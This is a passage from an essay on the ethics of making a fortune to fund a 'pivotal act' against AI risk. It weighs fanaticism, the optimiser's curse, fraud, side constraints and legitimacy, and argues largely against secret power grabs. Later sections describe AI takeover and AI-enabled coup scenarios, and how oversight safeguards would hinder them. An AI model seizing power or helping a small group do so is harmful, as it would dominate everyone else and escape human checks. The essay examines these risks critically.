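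Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets and save one person from malaria for certain, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but there's a tiny chance that it would let infinitely many happy lives exist. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is "surely not", but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

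One of Wilkinson's arguments builds up through a series of small trades. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Lowering the probability by another millionth of itself seems worthwhile too, if the number of lives rises enough. After about 11.5 million such trades, the chance of success has fallen to 1 in 100,000. If each trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. He accepts that a critic can deny that every trade is an improvement, and may see little wrong with doing so.

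He then argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept one of two odd conclusions. The first is that they might prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance of some vast good to saving one life, yet prefer saving a thousand lives to the same chance of a good a thousand times larger. The second is that there are two almost identical probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

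One way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how much an outcome can count, so that extra lives add less and less as the total approaches the cap. Wilkinson also points out that whether a gamble is worth taking can then depend on how well people's lives went in ancient Egypt, even though nothing anyone does now will change that.

Other ways of avoiding fanaticism face a problem when people are very unsure how good the past was. If the uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to bring the total value of the world above any given level, and more likely for some levels. Almost everyone agrees that this makes the gamble the better choice. But suppose the uncertainty is all about the Indus Valley civilisation, and years of study would remove it. You would have to prefer the gamble today, knowing that whatever you learned, you would then judge it no better than the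 safe option.

These are serious problems, but there are still good reasons to ignore tiny probabilities. Nobody can estimate a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, and a fanatic is easy to exploit. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his gun gets a man's wallet by promising him an enormous reward for it. The man doesn't believe the promise, but the mugger can always make the reward large enough to outweigh the man's doubts.

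Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that 1% is nothing, but it gives little support to the mugger's argument.

Any cut-off also causes problems when many people use it. Suppose 100,000 people each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster. If all of them try, there's a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, but nobody will try if they all ignore chances below 1 in 10,000.

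For somebody choosing between a fortune and a research job, the dispute matters less than it might seem. Both options do good by making survival more likely, so the value of survival scales both equally. If the researcher adds 1 in 20,000 to the chance of survival and the gambler adds 1 in 100,000, the researcher does five times as much good whether the future holds eight billion people or trillions. The same goes for the backfire, because a larger future multiplies the harm of lowering the chance of survival by as much as it multiplies the benefit of raising it.

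Fanaticism does matter if the alternative is funding bednets, because a large enough future can then outweigh any number of lives saved today. But fanaticism would still favour the research job over the gamble.

### The optimiser's curse

People who reach conclusions like these have usually considered many plans and picked the one with the highest estimated value. Every estimate contains some error, and the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error was in its favour. It will therefore usually turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates were unbiased on average. This problem is known as the optimiser's curse, and it resembles the winner's curse in auctions, except that one person makes all the estimates.

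Suppose somebody compares 100 speculative plans whose true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the errors in the estimates are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 units, the best-looking plan will have an estimated value of about 7.9 units on average, but its true value will average only about 0.8.

Suppose they also compare 100 familiar plans, such as research jobs, whose true values vary just as much but whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of only half a unit. The best-looking familiar plan will have an estimate of about 2.8 and a true value of about 2.2. Anyone who goes by the estimates will choose the speculative plan, although the familiar one is nearly three times as good.

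Correcting for the curse doesn't always make a familiar plan the better choice. Ambitious plans may vary more in true value, and some could be extremely good. If their true values had a standard deviation of 3, the best-looking one would be worth about 5.3 units on average, making it the better choice even after the correction. A would-be billionaire needs some reason to think their options vary this much, and a high estimate isn't one, since the highest of 100 bad guesses would also be high.

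An estimate for seeking a fortune also depends on more numbers that could be wrong. If each of the four numbers in the chain is only twice as high as it should be, the product is 16 times too high. The person making the estimate will also have chosen this chain because it looked better than the others they thought of.

### Assuming that the plan will work

Someone may still argue that they have nothing to lose, because everyone will die anyway if money can't buy a pivotal act. On this view, they may as well plan as if it can.

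Yudkowsky considers this kind of reasoning in his "Death with Dignity" post. An imagined reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether to act as if it will work, since otherwise everyone is dead. Yudkowsky says no, because he thinks the reader has left the real world for a more comfortable imaginary one and can no longer do much good in the real one. If humanity does get a lucky break, he doesn't expect it to be the one a particular scheme needed, and people who have already assumed a specific break won't be ready for a different one.

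Suppose the would-be billionaire assumes that money is what's missing, and so replaces the 10% in the chain with 100%. The expected benefit rises from 0.001 points to 0.01 points, while the expected harm from a backfire stays at 0.001. An attempt that had no net expected benefit now seems to do ten times as much good as harm, even though only the assumption has changed.

The assumption is harmless in one case, where humanity has no chance at all if money isn't what's missing. A backfire can then make things worse only in the 10% of cases where money is what's missing. Its expected harm falls to 0.0001 points, against an expected benefit of 0.001, so the attempt does ten times as much good as harm.

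The reader's argument is therefore valid, but only if "we're all dead otherwise" is literally true or very close to it. If humanity has even a 1% chance of surviving without the fortune, a failed attempt can reduce that chance. Hardly anyone who says we're doomed has good enough reasons to rule out a 1% chance, and Yudkowsky himself used "0%" loosely.

The number of such assumptions a person makes also matters. Someone who assumes that they will get the fortune, that money is what's missing and that the act will work is planning for a situation with a probability of 1 in 50,000. Even if they prepare for it very well, in the other 49,999 cases they will have spent ten years on a company that failed or a fortune they can't use, and they will have no plan for what to do next.

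People can still work on something that will matter only if other things go well, as most alignment researchers do, but they have to keep counting the cases in which those things go badly. If the would-be billionaire does that, and humanity has a 10% chance of survival without them, their fortune will be responsible for about one in 10,000 of the cases in which humanity survives. In nearly all the others, what matters is whether the attempt made things worse for everyone else who was trying to help.

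## Ethical objections to the means and to the end

People may object to seeking a fortune for the sake of humanity's survival because of how someone gets the money or what they want it for. A banker who embezzles from pensioners to buy malaria nets has a good aim but a wrongful method. Someone who earns $20 billion honestly and spends it on a secret attempt to disable every rival AI project has cheated nobody, but has still made an enormous decision for everyone else.

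According to step 5 of the argument, neither sort of objection outweighs the gain in humanity's chances. Objections to the means mostly concern reckless or unlawful acquisition, though founding an AI company also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Objections to the end apply to all three routes, because it matters little to the rest of the world whether the people who take control of its future got their money honestly.

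### Side constraints and their limits

Most people think there are things you may not do to someone even for a good cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rules against such acts side constraints, because they limit how a person may pursue a goal and aren't goals themselves. Someone whose goal is to minimise fraud would commit one fraud to prevent two, but someone who accepts a side constraint against fraud wouldn't, even though more fraud would then take place.

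Some of these rules are law in finance. A reader of Aaronson's post on FTX gave the example of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008. American law required the bank to keep its customers' assets separate from its own, even if it had a good use for the money. Those assets therefore survived the bankruptcy, but hedge funds that dealt with the bank's London arm had no such protection and had to wait with the other creditors.

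Founding an AI company usually breaks no such rule, since the investors and staff know roughly what they are joining. But people outside the company bear some of the risk too. If a new company raised the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths, nearly all among people who had no say. A constraint against imposing any risk without consent would be too strict, since it would forbid driving. Drivers, however, need licences and insurance under laws that pedestrians can vote to change, and the rules for AI companies are much looser.

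An absolute side constraint looks wrong when the stakes are high enough. Threshold deontology is the view that the constraint holds until breaking it would prevent some very large amount of harm. You may not kill one person to save five, but perhaps you may to save a million. The threshold is awkward to place. If it is 10,000 lives, you may not kill one person to save 9,999, but you may to save one more. Still, eight billion lives would pass any threshold, which looks like what step 5 needs.

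The would-be billionaire, however, has only a tiny chance of saving those lives. The hypothetical attempt in the previous section had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, which saves 80,000 lives on average. If the threshold applies to the average number of lives saved, the would-be billionaire may steal. So may anyone else who believes they have such a chance, including two people whose plans would ruin each other. If the threshold instead requires near certainty that breaking the rule will prevent the harm, nobody raising a fortune for a pivotal act comes close to meeting it.

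A defender of constraints would answer that there is no reason to prefer the looser reading, and the cases that make the view attractive support this answer. People who would kill one person to save a million are imagining that the million will actually be saved.

A LessWrong commenter suggested a way to keep a rule and still allow exceptions. In the commenter's example, someone who tortures a prisoner to find a nuclear bomb in New York should be tried, convicted and then pardoned. This requires the person who breaks the rule to submit to other people's judgement afterwards. A fraudster who hides what he did isn't willing to do that, and a group that had just carried out a successful pivotal act might be too powerful to put on trial.

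### What the bank robber leaves out

Yudkowsky's objection in "Death with Dignity" rests on consequences rather than side constraints. He writes that some people, when asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, and what would happen if everybody with a good cause did the same. They count all of these as consequences, so they conclude that they shouldn't rob banks under consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results.

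Other people, when judging a robbery meant to help the poor, count only the benefit to the poor who get the money. If someone points out the other consequences, they take this as an argument against consequentialism, which they still think recommends the robbery. Yudkowsky advises them to stop calculating expected utilities and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

Yudkowsky's imagined reader proposes lying to supporters about how much hope there is, so that his faction will have plenty of resources if an opportunity comes up. The reader then protests that effective altruists already know they shouldn't rob banks. Yudkowsky answers that the people he has in mind would also recognise the problem in a new case with different details, and that the reader has just failed to.

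One objection to raising capital by deception is that if good people lie, nobody can treat what they say as evidence, and they lose the ability to coordinate with others or among themselves. A founder who warns about AI needs people to believe him. Once investors learn that he lied about his accounts, they have good reason to doubt his warnings too, and to doubt anyone who shared a platform with him.

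One commenter suspected that people often cite hidden consequences because they are uncomfortable about breaking a popular rule. They can look for bad side effects until they have enough to object, then stop, while still calling themselves utilitarians. The warning is fair, because an honest count would also include unexpected benefits.

For fraud, though, it's hard to think of a surprise that would help as much as exposure would hurt. The scheme has to stay hidden from every auditor, journalist and unhappy employee for years, and one failure can end it. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky calls choices like this "black swan bets", which go well until something the person didn't account for wipes out all their gains.

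### Self-serving error

Even someone who tries to weigh every consequence may weigh them in their own favour. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves once they had it, because those who did this left more descendants. They didn't need to plan it, so a revolutionary can be sincere about his ideals until he wins power.

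If so, the feeling that everyone would be better off with you in charge is poor evidence that they would be. Yudkowsky recommends a seemingly contradictory rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so *would* benefit the tribe. He avoids saying "when it seems to benefit the tribe" because everyone would reply that in their own case it really would.

Suppose fraud is for the best in one of every 1,000 situations where somebody is tempted by it, and that the founder always recognises those cases but also mistakes 2% of the others for them. When fraud seems right to him, it is right only about 5% of the time.

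*Ethical Injunctions* warns that redoing the calculation with this in mind may not help, because the same corruption could affect the second calculation. In the example, a second check with an independent 2% error rate would raise the 5% to 71%. But if the founder repeats his first mistake nine times out of ten, the second check only raises it from 4.8% to 5.3%. He needs someone else to check, which is hard to arrange when he is planning a fraud.

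This argument is weaker when the stakes are very high. A 5% chance of being right is good enough if being right gains more than 20 times what being wrong loses. Someone who thinks a fraud might save humanity, and would otherwise only cost some investors their money, will go ahead. The argument rules out the fraud only if mistaken attempts also damage humanity's chances, by at least about a twentieth as much as correct ones improve them. That may well be true of frauds committed in the name of AI safety, since a scandal can discredit the whole field, but it requires a separate argument.

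Several commenters also doubted the evolutionary story. One said Yudkowsky hadn't shown that power corrupts anybody. Another said people needn't change at all, because the favours for friends that make a builder a good friend would make a politician corrupt. The evidence that powerful people are less honest is thin. An economist who sold bagels in offices, with a cash box for payment, found that people on the executive floor stole more, but perhaps dishonest people are more likely to get promoted. These doubts do little to justify fraud, because the rule depends only on people having the bias, whether it evolved or was learned.

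People also persuade themselves that they aren't breaking the rule, so a firm resolution never to steal won't restrain someone who thinks he is borrowing. A commenter had met shoplifters who argued that the shop had exploited its workers, so it never rightfully owned the goods and taking them wasn't theft. Bankman-Fried's claim that there were always enough assets to repay FTX's customers is another example.

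### Breaking rules for a very small chance

The commenter who would accept rule-breaking for a gain of one in a hundred thousand was replying to "Death with Dignity". The commenter wrote that dignity exists only in human minds and that in nature only outcomes count, however hard people try. The commenter also suggested halting the world's semiconductor supply chains indefinitely and setting computing back by several years. Another idea was to let a researcher work while taking methamphetamine and LSD, with a colleague controlling an electrode in the pleasure centres of the researcher's brain.

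Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, asked whether the world would then be saved. The commenter said the plans to slow computing would buy time for a lucky break, but admitted to not being well calibrated about chances below 1%. The reply was that even if the plan worked, they would have done the bad thing and everyone would almost certainly die anyway. It would also have damaged the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for real opportunities.

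Another participant said that most people's estimates of such small effects are wrong, and often have the wrong sign. Suppose each plan either raises or lowers the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. If the planner gets the direction right 60% of the time, the average gain is a fifth of what they claimed. At 50% there is no average gain, and at 40% the plan lowers the chance of survival on average. The plan's victims are harmed in all three cases. A person who can't tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% chance probably doesn't know how often they get the direction right.

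The commenter's principle survives this objection up to a point, since an action that really did save 80,000 lives on average would justify telling a small lie. But the replies show that the principle can't be applied with estimates this bad, and that the proposed plans were much worse than small lies.

### If a wrongful plan really would work

Yudkowsky writes that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", which leaves open whether he would compromise them for an act that would succeed. In the same post he describes himself as relatively safe to be around, because he won't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he thinks no such act exists. He asks readers not to take this as a promise to behave well.

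So most of the restraint comes from his pessimism. If a scheme in a field like alignment seems certain to work even to him, he gives it perhaps a 50% chance, and if it seems 40% likely to work, he gives it no chance. With the odds lowered this much, hardly any wrongful plan is worth attempting. A reader who accepts the bargain but doesn't lower the odds in the same way could conclude that their own scheme qualifies.

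*Ethical Injunctions* describes a real case that Yudkowsky thinks may have qualified. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry that was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman had found them on board and let them stay because Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo. They didn't warn him about the bomb. Eighteen people died and 29 survived. Yudkowsky says of the sinking, "I can't say a word against it," even though he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a nuclear weapon anyway.

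He sounds stricter in an essay published in October 2008, which LessWrong later revisited under the title *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*. It defends the philosopher Fichte, who said he wouldn't break his word even to save humanity. Yudkowsky's example is a serial killer who confesses to a priest only because he knows that priests never tell, which gives the priest a chance to talk him out of killing again. If people can guess that you'd lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they won't believe you when it is. A commenter on the later discussion read Yudkowsky as choosing to have the opportunity to save the world, not as putting honour above it.

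Another commenter asked what Haukelid should have done if he'd had to promise not to harm the ship before being allowed aboard. The reasoning used to justify sinking the ferry implies that he should still sink it, while the principle that a priest must keep confessions secret implies that he should keep his promise.

The two standards fit together better if the strict one covers only opportunities that other people's trust creates. A priest hears confessions only because penitents rely on the rule of secrecy. FTX held its customers' money only because they relied on its promise to look after it, and any fraud to raise capital depends on trust in the same way. If people knew that founders who fear AI would steal deposits whenever doing so would save the world, nobody would deposit money with one. Yudkowsky's position can therefore forbid fraud even when a particular fraud would succeed. It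 applies much less to a wrongful act like the sinking of the ferry, where the wrong to the passengers didn't depend on any promise to them.

He can't go quite as far as a believer in side constraints, however, because he doesn't think moral prohibitions are right in themselves. He would let a society of well-calibrated AIs do without this one. He compares a successful breach to a winning lottery ticket. Some ticket always wins, but nobody is justified in buying one because they believe it will win. On this view, a fraudster who did save the world would have acted on an unjustified belief. Believers in side constraints would add that the fraudster wronged his customers.

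### Deciding for everyone

Even if the money was made ethically and the pivotal act would work, one objection remains, which is that a small group would be settling humanity's future by itself. Nate Soares, who has heard this objection often, answers it in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He agrees that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration should manage the arrival of AGI. Because no such collaboration exists, he thinks the job of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be "at ground zero".

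One critic described the usual plan, in which an aligned AI takes charge and stops anybody else from ever interfering, as "a coup to end all coups". Another called a pivotal act an attempt to turn a political problem into a technological one, and argued that if the whole world agreed to such an act, it would just be regulation. A ban on building AGI restricts people's freedom, this critic said, so either most people agree to it and enforce it on the rest, or a minority imposes it with overwhelming power.

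A defender replied that the acts they had in mind don't physically interfere with anyone. A small group would use AI to develop working copies of human brains, and the copies would build an AI that persuades the world to step back without deceiving or manipulating it. This answers the charge of violence but doesn't fully answer the charge that a few people are deciding for everyone, because the group would choose whose brains to copy and when to trust the result.

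Legitimacy is a more useful test than consent, because nobody could get eight billion people to consent to any policy on AI, including letting companies carry on as they are. A group's power is legitimate if the people it affects have some fair way to choose, challenge and remove the group. A private group planning in secret fails this test almost by definition, though a government can also fail it badly.

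### Domination under a kind master

The republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit, offers one objection to illegitimate power that applies even when its owners use it well. On this view, you are dominated if someone else can interfere in your life whenever they like, even if they never do. A slave with a kind owner may go undisturbed for years, but only because the owner happens to be in a good mood, so the slave has reason to watch that mood closely and avoid giving offence.

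After a pivotal act, every government might be in the position of a slave, dependent on a master's goodwill. A group that destroyed the world's AI chips, for example, would have shown that it can reach into any country and that no army can stop it. Even if the group wanted only safety from AI, other people would have to hope that it and its leaders' successors continued to want only that.

The forum post *AI-enabled coups*, which accompanied a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, shows how close a pivotal act is to the danger it is meant to prevent. In a simple story of AI takeover, humanity builds a superhuman AI that is misaligned, wants power and seizes it for itself. The coup story differs in that a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for them. The report is mainly about coups in a single country, but the post adds that a person who wanted to rule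 the world might do best to take over the United States first, or whichever country leads in AI, and go on from there.

Anybody planning an AI-enabled pivotal act is trying to bring about the first two stages of the second story. Only their intentions separate them from the plotters, and outsiders can't inspect those intentions. Even their colleagues might not be able to. Soldiers and officials have stopped many coups by refusing to take part, and AI would remove that check too. The obvious safeguards, such as requiring several independent people to approve the AI's actions and letting outsiders audit it, would make a secret pivotal act harder for the same reason they'd make a coup harder.

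Defenders can say that it's better to be dominated than dead, and they are right if those are the options. Suppose a pivotal act would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 60%, but one success in five would end in a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The chance of a good outcome still rises from 10% to 48%. But for someone who thinks the act would raise the chance of survival from 70% to 85%, the same risk of tyranny lowers the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 68%. The act then does harm even by the standard of maxipok, which counts such a tyranny as a failure.

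So the case for tolerating domination depends on a pessimism about AI that many of the people who would have to live under the group's power don't share. They would be giving up their independence because of a risk estimate they think is much too high.

### Replies from risk, rescue and restraint

Defenders of pivotal acts correctly point out that AI developers already risk everyone's lives without asking. This weakens any objection that assumes people have agreed to the present situation, and it supports something like a right of self-defence against the developers. But self-defence has limits, and melting all the world's GPUs would also destroy those in hospitals and teenagers' gaming computers, whose owners threaten nobody. A group that builds its own AGI to do this also imposes the risk it complains of, so it can't claim to be a bystander defending itself.

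Another reply, from a defender of pivotal acts on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the group to firefighters, who should put out a fire and ask for everyone's input afterwards instead of voting on the procedure while the building burns. The defender limited this argument to preventing everyone's death in the near future, so it wouldn't justify the same haste in curing cancer, even though that is urgent too.

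People accept rescue without consent in emergencies. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger, because the stranger can't answer and would almost certainly agree. But the people a pivotal act would rescue can answer, and many would refuse. Their refusal doesn't settle the matter as a patient's would, because they can't refuse on behalf of others who would die too, but it does mean that the rescuers can't assume agreement.

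Firefighters also differ from the group in that a public authority gave them the power to break down your door and can take it away. Someone who plans to spend ten years making a fortune before performing a pivotal act has time to ask for such authority in advance. Soares's defence covers people who happen to be at ground zero, but it's much weaker for people who went to great trouble to get there.

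The group might answer that asking the public for permission would alert its enemies. A forum post on such decisions warns against always using the risk of leaks as a reason not to consult anyone. People can often get advice about a hypothetical case before it becomes real, and the post recommends including somebody who has no money or power at stake. That would catch some mistakes, but consulting a trusted adviser is far from getting the public's permission.

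The strongest reply to the worry about domination is that the group would do one limited thing and then hand power back. Soares wants this. He says it would be a tragedy for any modern society to lock in its current values, as it would have been for the Romans to lock in theirs 2,000 years ago. He thinks the group should stop people from destroying themselves and then leave the future to some healthy process in which humanity can keep maturing.

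In *We should think about the pivotal act again*, Barten raises the problem that people could build new chips. If the group keeps destroying new factories until researchers solve alignment, it could be doing so for decades, and the group itself decides when the emergency is over. Rulers who took emergency powers have often kept them by declaring that the emergency continued.

Some acts would avoid this. The fifty uploaded researchers wouldn't need to coerce anybody, and if they published a cheap method of alignment, there would be no power to hand back. But they would experience a century in what was four days for everyone else, which would give them time to think of other uses for their advantage.

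Yudkowsky once hoped to hand the future to humanity through the AI itself. In 2004 he proposed building one that would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky wrote then that having an ethical duty to do something "does not absolve me of the consequence". Under this plan it shouldn't matter much who builds the AI, because anyone who did it properly would get the same result. A critic has pointed out how badly this fits with the belief that values are fragile and that an AI with slightly wrong ones would ruin the future. If a small error matters that much, and people's values differ even after long reflection, then it matters a great deal whose values the AI starts from. I

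 know of no defender who has a full answer to that, a sceptic might fairly say, and until there is one, the promise to hand power back asks for a lot of trust.

### Whether honest money is innocent

Almost none of the objections to means apply to earning money lawfully. Aaronson still thinks it is very good to make billions to give away, and he condemns Bankman-Fried for lying and raiding customers' deposits. Blaming Bankman-Fried for being a crypto billionaire who talked about effective altruism is too easy on him, because it distracts from what he did. An honest investor should not be condemned for resembling him either.

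That verdict assumes the money goes to good causes that don't force anything on anyone. Legitimacy depends on what the donor pays for, since honest earnings don't make a forcible pivotal act legitimate, any more than a lawfully purchased gun makes a robbery lawful. Someone who funds a public campaign for a treaty still needs governments and voters to agree, though a very rich person has much more influence over them than others do. Someone who funds a secret AGI project is acting without seeking that agreement. The founder of an AI company has to meet the same test and also justify the risk that the company imposes while it raises the money.

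Even a benevolent billionaire has power that nobody voted for. If one donor pays most of the salaries in alignment research, researchers may hesitate to say that his favourite plan is bad. He needn't threaten anyone for this to happen, and they may never find out how he would have reacted to criticism. Recommending a friend for a job does little harm, but someone with $20 billion who funds only people he likes can shape an entire field without noticing.

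However, a donor has less power than a ruler. People can turn down his grants, other donors can fund his critics, and a government can tax him or restrict what he pays for. These checks weaken as his share of the field's money grows, and they fail if he uses the money to build something governments can't stop.

He could strengthen them by giving up control. An independent board whose members he can't dismiss could decide on the grants, and he could put the money into a trust so that he can't take it back if he dislikes the results. Donors who only want more alignment research can do this and lose little. A person who wants to perform a pivotal act can't, because the board may well refuse to fund it. In one LessWrong discussion, people had to choose between a world where all governments commit to solving alignment together and a world where only the person choosing has a program that would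 align an AGI. One participant preferred the first, but said they would consider the second more seriously if they were a billionaire or a dictator.
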